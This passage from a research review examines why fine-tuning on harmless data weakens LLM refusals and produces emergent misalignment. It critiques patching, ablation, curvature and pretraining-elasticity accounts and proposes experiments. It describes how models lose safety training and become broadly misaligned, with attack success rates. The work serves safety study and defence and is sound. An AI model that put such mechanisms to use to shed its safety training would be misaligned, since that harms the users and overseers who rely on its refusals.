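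They estimated the Fisher information from gradients on refusals. Safety training had lowered the curvature in the steepest direction by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 in the matrix that produces the output of the last feed-forward block. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding rise for those questions was only a factor of 1.2.

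Part of this contrast may just be another measure of the loss of refusal. The curvature estimate averages squared gradients on refusals, and these grow when refusals become less probable. If the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.97 to 0.30, the squared gradient with respect to its logit grows more than 500-fold, from 0.0009 to 0.49. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so the gradients on correct answers probably grew much less. But larger gradients on refusals would tend to raise the estimated curvature in every layer, so they don't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

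It is also unclear whether curvature rose before or after refusal broke. High curvature would make refusal easy to break, but the aligned model had low curvature, and Guo and colleagues measured the rise after refusal had broken. Measuring both every few steps would show which came first.

For the patching experiment, they used the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning. They measured a refusal margin, which is the highest logit among a set of refusal words minus the highest among a set of compliance words. At the position where the answer begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after a given layer with the aligned model's, and computed

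$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. Patching after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference, and the reverse patch turned the aligned model's margin negative. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change in behaviour.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because this patch has to restore nearly everything. Only two operations remain after the last layer:

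$$\text{logits}=W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{last}})$$

$W$ and the normalisation both act on the single state that the researchers replaced. If fine-tuning had left them unchanged, the patched model would produce exactly the aligned model's logits, and the effect would be 100%. The missing 3.1% presumably reflects small changes to them. The patch would have worked just as well if all the damage had been in the third layer.

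Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for patches between two requests in the same model. If the output depends on the request only through a set of activations, replacing the whole set always reproduces the full effect of changing the request. The final state is one such set, and so are the states of all the tokens at any one layer.

The patches at earlier layers are more informative. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grows with depth and becomes dominant at the last layer. This suggests that giving the last layer an aligned input for the current token was not enough. Fine-tuning may have damaged that layer's own parameters, but the result could also arise because the layer's attention heads draw on the states of earlier tokens, which still came from the fine-tuned model.

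A better test would put the aligned model's last layer into the fine-tuned model and leave the other parameters unchanged. Suppose the margin is 4 in the aligned model and −4 in the fine-tuned one. If the swap raised the margin only to −3, it would recover one of the eight points lost, even though patching the whole final state would recover nearly all of them. If the swap raised the margin to 3, Guo and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. Swapping a different layer would be a matched control, and putting the fine-tuned last layer into the aligned model would show whether the layer's effect depends on the rest of the model. This experiment would also provide evidence about the link between training and the internal state, because it reverses particular changes that training made.

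Guo and colleagues have other evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. When they converted the fine-tuned model's intermediate states into logits, the logits of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher. Starting answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The opening phrase is weak evidence, though. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a pretrained Llama-2 with no safety training also rarely gives a harmful answer after a refusal opening. The phrase might therefore work even if fine-tuning had erased everything the model learned from safety training. The return to 0% ASR after ten safety examples is more suggestive, but one would need to know how many examples a model without safety training needs to reach the same rate.

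### When a part seems to do more than the whole

Researchers can patch a single direction instead of the whole activation, but this can mislead them in another way. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Changing the request raises the first number from 0 to 1, but the output depends only on the second, which stays at 0. Patching the whole activation therefore doesn't change the output.

Suppose researchers patch only the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The change from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lies partly along the diagonal, so the patch moves the activation to (0.5, 0.5). The second number rises from 0 to 0.5, which changes the output. The diagonal seems to carry information from the request to the output, although it never does so in the unpatched network.

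*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The patched direction combines a disconnected part, which cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect it but normally doesn't vary. One of the paper's checks is to remove the disconnected part from the direction and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is the same in both runs, so the effect disappears, revealing the illusion.

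Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also trace much of the problem to how the search method is trained. Some methods search for the direction whose patch changes the output most. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, one method's directions score a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect that the network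 itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

A search for the direction that best restores refusal could find one that fine-tuning never changed. Researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, and be suspicious if patching their direction alone restores much more refusal. The risk is smaller for directions computed from activations alone, such as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of answer, because they aren't selected for the size of their effect.

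### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can also have a misleadingly small effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many individual attention heads.

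*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a component that seems to switch on as a backup when another is removed was active all along. Suppose one component adds 6 points to a model's refusal margin, and another responds to it by subtracting 2, which leaves 4. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the margin falls by 4 points, not 6. The second component's contribution has risen from −2 to 0, which looks like a backup switching on.

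Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict, and moved their activations in steps from the value for one verdict to the value for the other. Then they measured how much other components contributed at each step. According to their theory, the contribution of a component $r$ should follow a straight line:

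$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

$\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neurons are set to the values they have for the opposite verdict. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then jump.

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two others, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The results cover a single task with one-word answers, and the researchers chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so refusal may work differently.

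Their dose scale also shows why pruning is hard to interpret. If a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 1 for false ones, the midpoint is 3. Pruning the neuron sets it to zero, which removes the information but also pushes the activation below its value for false statements, giving a dose of −1.5. In a study of fine-tuning, it is more natural to restore a component to its value before fine-tuning.

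### Same location, same function?

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and asked whether all three became misaligned through the same attention heads.

For each model, they averaged the activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones, and took the difference as a misalignment direction. Then they patched one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream at layer 23 towards that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five in every model.

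To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they let each fine-tuned model write answers while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. As a control, they replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
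| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Intervening on the selected heads reduced misalignment more than intervening on any of the random sets, without making the answers less coherent. The selected heads therefore contribute to the misalignment, but they account for only part of it, and for the smallest share in the medical model.

The meaning of the shared locations is less clear. Two random lists of five heads out of 368 would share a head only about 7% of the time, but chance is too weak a baseline because all three models started from the same parameters and all the selected heads are in the six layers just before layer 23. Some heads may influence layer 23 strongly after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads in a model trained on good medical advice would test this. Haseeb and Tahir did train such a model, and replacing the five medical heads in it hardly changed its preference between aligned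 and misaligned answers.

Heads in the same place could still do different things. To compare their functions, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another and measured the target's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, using fixed pairs of answers. They computed

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{transplant}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

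where $S$ is the preference. A recovery of 1 means that another model's heads have the same effect as the target's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model.

The heads are thus partly interchangeable, which is better evidence of a shared function than their location is. But two heads can have the same effect on a preference while computing different things. A transplant from the model trained on good advice would also show how much of the recovery is specific to misalignment. The replacement and transplant tests used only nine questions and one training run per dataset. A head's output depends on everything before it, so these results don't show that training changed the heads themselves.

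### Removing a subspace during training

Nadaf intervened both during and after training, using a subspace taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer after two different prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious. Because only the prompt changed, the difference between the activations reflected what the prompt said about the writer.

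Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The subspace existed before fine-tuning, so it cannot be a by-product of the misalignment.

Nadaf also used the first-step calculation to forecast the effects of training on insecure and educational code. Across the test questions, the forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far training shifted the model towards the misaligned answer, at every checkpoint from step 20 to step 375. But the forecast from insecure code predicted the results of training on educational code nearly as well, and vice versa. The forecast therefore shows which questions fine-tuning affects most, but not which dataset does more harm.

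The interventions had much clearer results. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and removed the subspace at three layers throughout training:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed during training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% |
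| Subspace removed after training | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Random subspace removed after training | 28.2% | 27.9% |

When testing the models trained without the subspace, Nadaf no longer removed it. The 0.0% rate therefore reflects what the parameters had learned, so the experiment tests the link from training to the internal state. The rate stayed near zero after a second pass through the data. The answers also became more coherent, which makes general damage to the model a poor explanation.

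Steering the original model along the subspace's main direction produced misalignment without any further training. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as steering strength increased, while a random vector of the same length had no effect at the same strengths. At the highest strength, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical residual-stream vector. Steering shows that this direction can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning moves the model this far along it.

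Removing the subspace from the gradients had no effect. In that experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write into the residual stream and stopped them from changing along the subspace. The activations could still move along the subspace, because the matrices' existing parameters responded to changed inputs. This result counts against the simple idea that training causes misalignment by pushing these matrices along the persona subspace. The comparison with the successful removal is not exact, because that run trained more kinds of matrices.

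Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The trained model may have other mechanisms that produce misaligned answers, or removing the subspace at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a somewhat larger effect in a related model, where removing that model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

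Editing the parameters after training worked even less well. In one of three attempts, Nadaf removed the subspace from the matrices that write into the residual stream. Steering still produced misalignment at the same dose, and about 97% of the subspace had re-formed in the activations.

The random control is weaker than it appears in the table. Four random directions in a residual stream of 5,120 numbers carry on average about 0.08% of its squared length, so removing them hardly disturbs the model, while the persona subspace carries much more. Nadaf acknowledges this mismatch and that the control used only one random subspace. The study also extracted subspaces for writing style and topic. Removing one of those during training would be a fairer comparison if the model uses it about as much as the persona subspace.

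### Blocked generalisation or blocked learning?

A more serious problem is that the model may not have learned the narrow task of giving risky financial advice, which Nadaf had required in advance. It gave such advice in 90.2% of scored answers without the intervention, but in none when the subspace was removed during training. The intervention may have prevented misalignment from spreading beyond finance, or it may have prevented the model from learning the bad advice at all, in which case there was nothing to generalise.

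The results can't settle this, partly because the two measures overlap. The judge's alignment score helps decide both whether an answer is broadly misaligned and whether it is bad financial advice. Anything that raises that score on all questions will therefore also make the model appear to have unlearned the narrow task. A model trained on good advice fully retained its task after the same removal, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because higher alignment scores could only improve its measured performance.

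Testing the model with the subspace still removed would help, because the model might have learned to give bad financial advice in that state and gone back to good advice when the subspace was restored. The training loss would also show whether it had learned the bad answers. If it had, removing the subspace would have changed how that learning carried over to the normal model.

If removing the subspace only slowed learning, the resulting model should look much like one from an ordinary run stopped early. Researchers could compare the two models at the same level of bad financial advice. If the model from the ordinary run were more misaligned on other subjects, the subspace would matter for generalisation in particular. The comparison needs a weaker removal that leaves some bad financial advice, because a model that gives none has learned too little to compare.

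Insecure code would be a cleaner test than financial advice, because researchers can check code for vulnerabilities without using an alignment score. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model by removing directions during training.

So far, Nadaf's experiment supports the claim that this model needs the subspace to become a bad financial adviser, but it doesn't show that the subspace makes a bad financial adviser generally misaligned. Nadaf also notes that all the measurements come from one model, trained with small adapters. Results can depend heavily on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with adapters, but only 0.3% were when they trained all the parameters.

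Steering during training can even increase the misalignment it was meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering along random directions of the same length didn't raise the rate, and the result held across three seeds at each size.

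Nadaf takes from their work the explanation that training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice takes an activation of 2 along the persona direction, and the researchers subtract 3 throughout training. The parameters then have to produce 5 to fit the data equally well, so the activation is 5 when the steering stops. Removing the direction creates no such pressure, because the activation along it stays at zero whatever the parameters do. By the same reasoning, adding 2 during training would leave nothing for the parameters to learn. Drake and Eberstadt describe a defence by Chen and colleagues that works this way, steering the model towards the unwanted trait during training.

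## How can rival explanations of the same failure be told apart?

Researchers have at least six explanations for why a model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data:

- Fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of the answer, and the rest follows from them.
- The gradients of the new task conflict with refusal.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends training towards parameters that refusal depends on.
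- The model still recognises harmful requests, but this recognition no longer leads to a refusal.
- The model slips back towards its pretrained behaviour.
- The optimiser took steps that were too large or too noisy.

Each explanation has some evidence, but most experiments tested only one at a time. Choosing between them requires experiments where they predict different results. The curvature and pretraining explanations come with mathematical theories, which should make their predictions easier to state precisely.

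### The curvature account

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often does a lot of harm to a model's alignment. If refusal depends on 100 directions in a model with 8 billion parameters, a random update would have only about one 80-millionth of its squared length along those directions, so it should do almost no harm. They propose that training starts out clear of the sensitive directions and then curves towards them.

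Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $\theta^*$ the parameters of the aligned model and $F$ the Fisher information for its refusals. The sensitive subspace consists of the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest, and $P$ projects onto it. The theory has three conditions:

1. Refusal is sensitive in only a few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
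2. Training starts almost at right angles to those directions, so $\|P\,g(\theta^*)\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns training towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)\|\ge\gamma$.

Here $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Its product with $g$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as training follows it.

A loss with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose refusal depends only on $b$, and the fine-tuning loss is

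$$L(a,b)=-a+c\,ab$$

Training starts with both parameters at zero, where the loss slopes only in the $a$ direction, so at first training raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. As $a$ grows, the loss gains a slope of $ca$ in the $b$ direction. After training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps), $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-ct^2/2$. Refusal is now at risk, although the first gradient did not affect it.

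For a real model, Springer and colleagues combine two results. The first is that the loss of refusal is quadratic in the movement of the parameters:

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta u$ is the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal answers. The other is a lower bound on how far training drifts into the sensitive subspace:

$$\big\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\big\|\ge\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t-Ct^3$$

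where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$ and $C$ is a constant. When the $t^2$ term dominates, squaring the drift gives a loss of at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. The loss of refusal would then grow with at least the fourth power of training time, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but their theorems only describe what happens if the three conditions hold, without proving that any real model meets those conditions. The theory also assumes that the aligned model already gives the ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real fine-tuning uses random batches and usually AdamW.

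The step from the two theorems to the fourth power has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. At $t=0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. Subtracting the error could therefore leave no lower bound.

The gap looks repairable in the ideal case where the first gradient has no first-order effect on the model's refusals. The $t^3$ error would then also vanish, because KL divergence can't be negative, and the loss would grow as $t^4$ unless the remaining terms happened to cancel. But this is a stronger requirement than the second condition, because the gradient would have to avoid every direction that affects refusal, including the less sensitive ones.

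Springer and colleagues also conclude that existing defences, which project updates away from sensitive directions, can't work for long, but their main theorem doesn't show this. If a program removes the part of every update that lies in a fixed subspace, the parameters never move within that subspace. The defence could still fail if the sensitive subspace rotates during training. They discuss rotation in an appendix, but as a correction to the drift of undefended training.

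### What the experiments measured

For the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every layer. The sample size explains some of this drop, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) provides further evidence of concentration, reporting that the gradient from a single refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a whole batch of them.

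They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and gave each result an overlap score:

$$\text{OS}=\Delta w^{\top}F\,\Delta w$$

where $\Delta w$ is the compressed change in the weights. When they trained all the parameters, harmful data and bad advice produced higher scores than ordinary harmless data. However, the score did not clearly pick out a set of Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected as dangerous, even though training on it raised Llama's average harm rating from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5. With adapters, the score had no clear relation to harm.

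The overlap score is weak evidence for the curvature account specifically. Apart from a factor of one half, it is the quadratic formula for the loss of refusal, so it comes close to measuring the failure itself. It also requires the weights of the finished model, so it can't be used to predict the failure before training. The score would be high whether the weights entered the sensitive subspace at the first step or curved into it later.

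The harm ratings also count against the claim that damage is unavoidable. In Llama, adapter training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics left the rating at 1.10, no higher than before. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling in the third condition because they considered that it would take too much computation. They also did not track the loss of refusal over time.

More direct evidence on curvature comes from Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which steers training towards regions where the fine-tuning loss is flatter. After 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-7B was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 63.3% and 75.4%. After 5,000 examples, ASAM made little difference in either model. Curvature may therefore contribute to early damage, more in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

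### Doubling the training time

The fourth-power law allows a sharper test, which is to double the length of a short training run. If training moves along sensitive directions from the start, the drift grows as $t$ and the loss of refusal as $t^2$, so doubling the run multiplies the loss of refusal by 4. Under the curvature account, the drift grows as $t^2$ and the loss of refusal as $t^4$, so doubling multiplies it by 16.

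Real runs may fall between these values. If the initial gradient overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, the loss will first grow with the square of time and later with the fourth power. When both sources of drift have contributed equally and point the same way, doubling the time multiplies the drift by 3 and the loss by 9. Measuring at several times would be better than relying on one doubling.

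The choice of measure matters even more, because a factor of 4 would be evidence against the curvature account if researchers measured divergence from the aligned model, but evidence for it if they measured ASR. The factors of 4 and 16 apply to the divergence, measured on answers that the aligned model itself would give. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the answers' probabilities. The ASR depends on those probabilities directly, so its rise would double under early drift and quadruple under the curvature account. The loss on refusals that someone else wrote can't replace the divergence, because it can change in direct proportion to time from the start.

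Learning-rate warmup can also make ordinary drift look like the curvature effect. The learning rate rises steadily during warmup, so the total distance trained grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and ordinary drift would produce a fourth-power curve if researchers plotted the loss against steps. Plotting the loss against the sum of the learning rates avoids this. AdamW can instead hide the curvature effect. Suppose the first gradient is 1 in a harmless parameter and 0.001 in a sensitive one. The gradient is almost orthogonal to the sensitive direction, but AdamW's first step moves both parameters about equally far. The test should therefore start with plain gradient descent and large batches.

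Timing is also a difficulty because both laws apply only near the start. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tracked 200-step runs that ended with weakened refusal. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points, including 9 in the first 25 steps. If it had grown with the square of time, it would have risen only 0.3 points by then, so the rise must already have been slowing. A useful test would have to compare much earlier checkpoints.

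Even a clean factor of 16 would not confirm the whole explanation, because anything that at first affects refusal only indirectly could produce it. Researchers should also measure the drift itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do something similar by dividing the change in a model's safety by its movement along a chosen direction. This distinguishes a model that is moving faster from one that has become more sensitive to movement.

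The coupling in the third condition may also be easier to measure than it seems. Computing all of $\nabla g$ is impractical, but the condition needs only its product with $g$:

$$\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)\approx\frac{g\big(\theta^*+h\,g(\theta^*)\big)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. This takes two gradient calculations, after which researchers can project the result onto the estimated sensitive directions.

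### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

The curvature account requires directions that matter for refusal but along which training on an unrelated task initially doesn't move the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weights of each pretrained model with those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed them most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the update along those directions.

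The alignment directions made mathematics training more effective than random directions did, but they also made harmful training more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions have large effects of any kind. In another experiment, they trained on mathematics with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability more. They also compared the main directions of different updates. If there were a region of parameter space specific to safety, harmful training and alignment should both have changed it, but the strongest overlap was often between harmful training and mathematics.

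These findings don't refute the first condition, because the directions in which alignment moved the weights most need not be those in which refusals are most sensitive. Fisher information measures that sensitivity, but Ponkshe and colleagues did not use it. Their results are a bigger problem for the second condition. If the most effective directions serve many tasks, an ordinary fine-tuning gradient will probably point partly along them from the first step. The loss of refusal would then grow with the square of time, and curvature would not be needed to explain it. Repeating the experiment with Fisher directions would show whether the gradient has this initial overlap.

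### The pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to two springs joined end to end. The stiff spring stands for the pretraining data and the weak one for the much smaller alignment data. When someone pulls on the pair, the weak spring stretches more. The paper calls the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

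The theory treats the model as a program that compresses text. It implies that a little new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{pretraining}}\;\propto\;|\mathcal D_{\text{alignment}}|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{alignment}}$$

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data should worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast.

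The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, so pretraining data can influence fine-tuning only through their earlier effect on the parameters. The theory doesn't describe how this happens.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state is easier than moving it further away. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text.

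The other prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly aligned models lose their alignment faster. Models that had trained on more safe examples did become unsafe faster when trained on unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. But unsafe examples directly train a model to give harmful answers, so these experiments don't show that harmless data cause a rebound.

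Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, developed the idea without the springs. They calculate how one training step changes the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect similar tokens and aligned and misaligned answers share no tokens, the change at one position is proportional to

$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{-\pi^+\sum_i(p_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(p_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i(p_i^+-p_i^-)\,q_i}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

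Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the token probabilities within each kind of answer, and $q$ gives the token frequencies in the training data.

If a model refuses 95% of the time, always with the same first token, the first rebound term is −0.95. If it split those refusals equally among ten first tokens, the term would be only −0.095. Refusals that always start the same way should therefore be easier to lose. The formula has no term for pretraining. Training on any text takes probability away from the answers the model currently favours, whatever it favoured before alignment.

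To test the role of uniformity, Huang and colleagues gave models safety training with four sets of answers, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles, and then trained them on harmless Alpaca examples. The models started out equally safe, but those with more uniform refusals lost their safety faster. The pattern held in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. However, all the models had already trained on Alpaca before the safety training. This may have sped up the damage, because Huang and colleagues also found that models relearn earlier training faster the second time. That may help explain why Alpaca did so much damage, but it doesn't easily explain why uniform refusals did worse. Because they could not measure the two forces directly, Huang and colleagues claim only that their experiments are consistent with their explanation.

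If models return towards pretraining, their outputs should end up closer to the pretrained model's than they were before fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues found that high-gradient examples left a model closer to its pretrained version than moderate-gradient ones did. But their comparison doesn't include how far the aligned model diverged from the pretrained one before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the high-gradient examples moved the model back or the moderate-gradient ones moved it further away.

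### Comparing the predictions

The table lists what each explanation predicts for five experiments on harmless data. A dash means that it makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Hold the first tokens in place | Use low-conflict data | Double a short run | Put back the aligned last layer | Take smaller steps, with equal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tokens | Refusal survives | – | – | – | – |
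| Gradient conflict | – | Refusal survives | Loss × 4 | – | Little change |
| Curvature | – | Refusal fails later | Loss × 16 | – | Little change |
| Output routing | – | – | – | Refusal returns | – |
| Pull towards pretraining | – | Refusal fails | – | – | Little change |
| Optimiser settings | – | – | – | – | Refusal survives |
| Result so far | Mixed | Refusal partly fails | Not run | Not run | Refusal mostly survives |

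The factor of 4 for gradient conflict is based on the assumption that the conflict lies along sensitive directions from the start. The mixed result in the first column comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose constraint on the first tokens protected refusal on database queries but did nothing on dialogue summaries without warmup. For low-conflict data, the attack success rate still rose above 50% in Llama-3.1, although some of the examples may have conflicted with refusals after all.

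The last column is the most informative so far. In the curvature theory, training follows a smooth path and smaller steps only trace it more accurately, so they should not protect refusal if the parameters move equally far. But Kim and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by using better optimiser settings, with no loss of task performance, and Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similar effect with ten steps of warmup. Step size therefore seems to matter in a way the curvature theory leaves out. The comparison is imperfect, because equal task performance doesn't guarantee that the parameters moved equally far.

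The dashes reflect a weakness in the explanations as well as in the table. The view that fine-tuning disturbs output routing is compatible with almost any result in the other four columns. Supporters of each explanation should commit to more predictions before anyone runs the experiments. Running all five experiments on one model and dataset would also help, since most of the existing results come from different models and datasets.

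### Crossing two explanations

Testing two explanations together can reveal things that separate tests miss. Researchers could fine-tune one model in four ways, with or without a constraint on the first tokens, and on either random or low-conflict data. The learning rate, warmup, batch size and number of steps would be the same in all four conditions. Here are three invented sets of results:

| | Neither change | Constraint only | Low-conflict data only | Both changes | Interaction |
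|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 60% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 0 |
| Either change is enough | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | +50 |
| Both changes are needed | 60% | 55% | 55% | 10% | −40 |

The main effect of a change is its average effect with and without the other change. In every row, both main effects are a reduction of 25 points. The interaction is what remains after adding up the separate effects:

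$$\text{interaction}=\text{ASR}_{\text{both}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{constraint}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{low conflict}}+\text{ASR}_{\text{neither}}$$

It is the only number that distinguishes the three rows, so a paper that reported only main effects would hide the answer.

If either change is enough, both probably interrupt the same process. For example, conflicting gradients might damage refusal by changing the first tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found an interaction of this kind between two other properties of harmless data in *Safety Offset Learning*. Refusal broke down badly only when both properties were present, although they ran only one seed per condition.

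If both changes are needed, the failure has redundant causes, either of which is enough to produce most of it. In the bottom row, the constraint alone lowers the ASR by only 5 points, so a team that tested nothing else might reject the early-token explanation. On low-conflict data, the same constraint lowers the ASR by 45 points. Woodward's definition of a contributing cause allows for this, because it concerns the effect of an intervention while other routes to the outcome are held fixed.

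Whether two changes appear to interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the top row, the first change lowers the ASR by 25 points, and adding the second lowers it by another 25, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But the first change divides the odds of a harmful answer by 2.8 and the second divides them by 4.8, which is an interaction on the odds scale. Researchers should therefore choose between percentage points and odds before they see the results.

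The two kinds of data also need to match in length and format, because short answers and lists can affect refusal in other ways. Researchers should check for conflict throughout training, since examples that start with little conflict may develop more. The optimiser settings have to be harsh enough to cause a failure, or there will be almost nothing for the other changes to prevent. Repeating the four conditions with gentler settings would test the optimiser explanation as well.

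An interaction takes more runs to detect than a simple difference. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, detecting a 20-point interaction with 80% power takes about 8 runs in each condition, or 32 in total. The variation may be smaller in practice. Cao and colleagues trained three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and the gap between the highest and lowest was typically 5 points, though it reached 26.

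### One process at several levels

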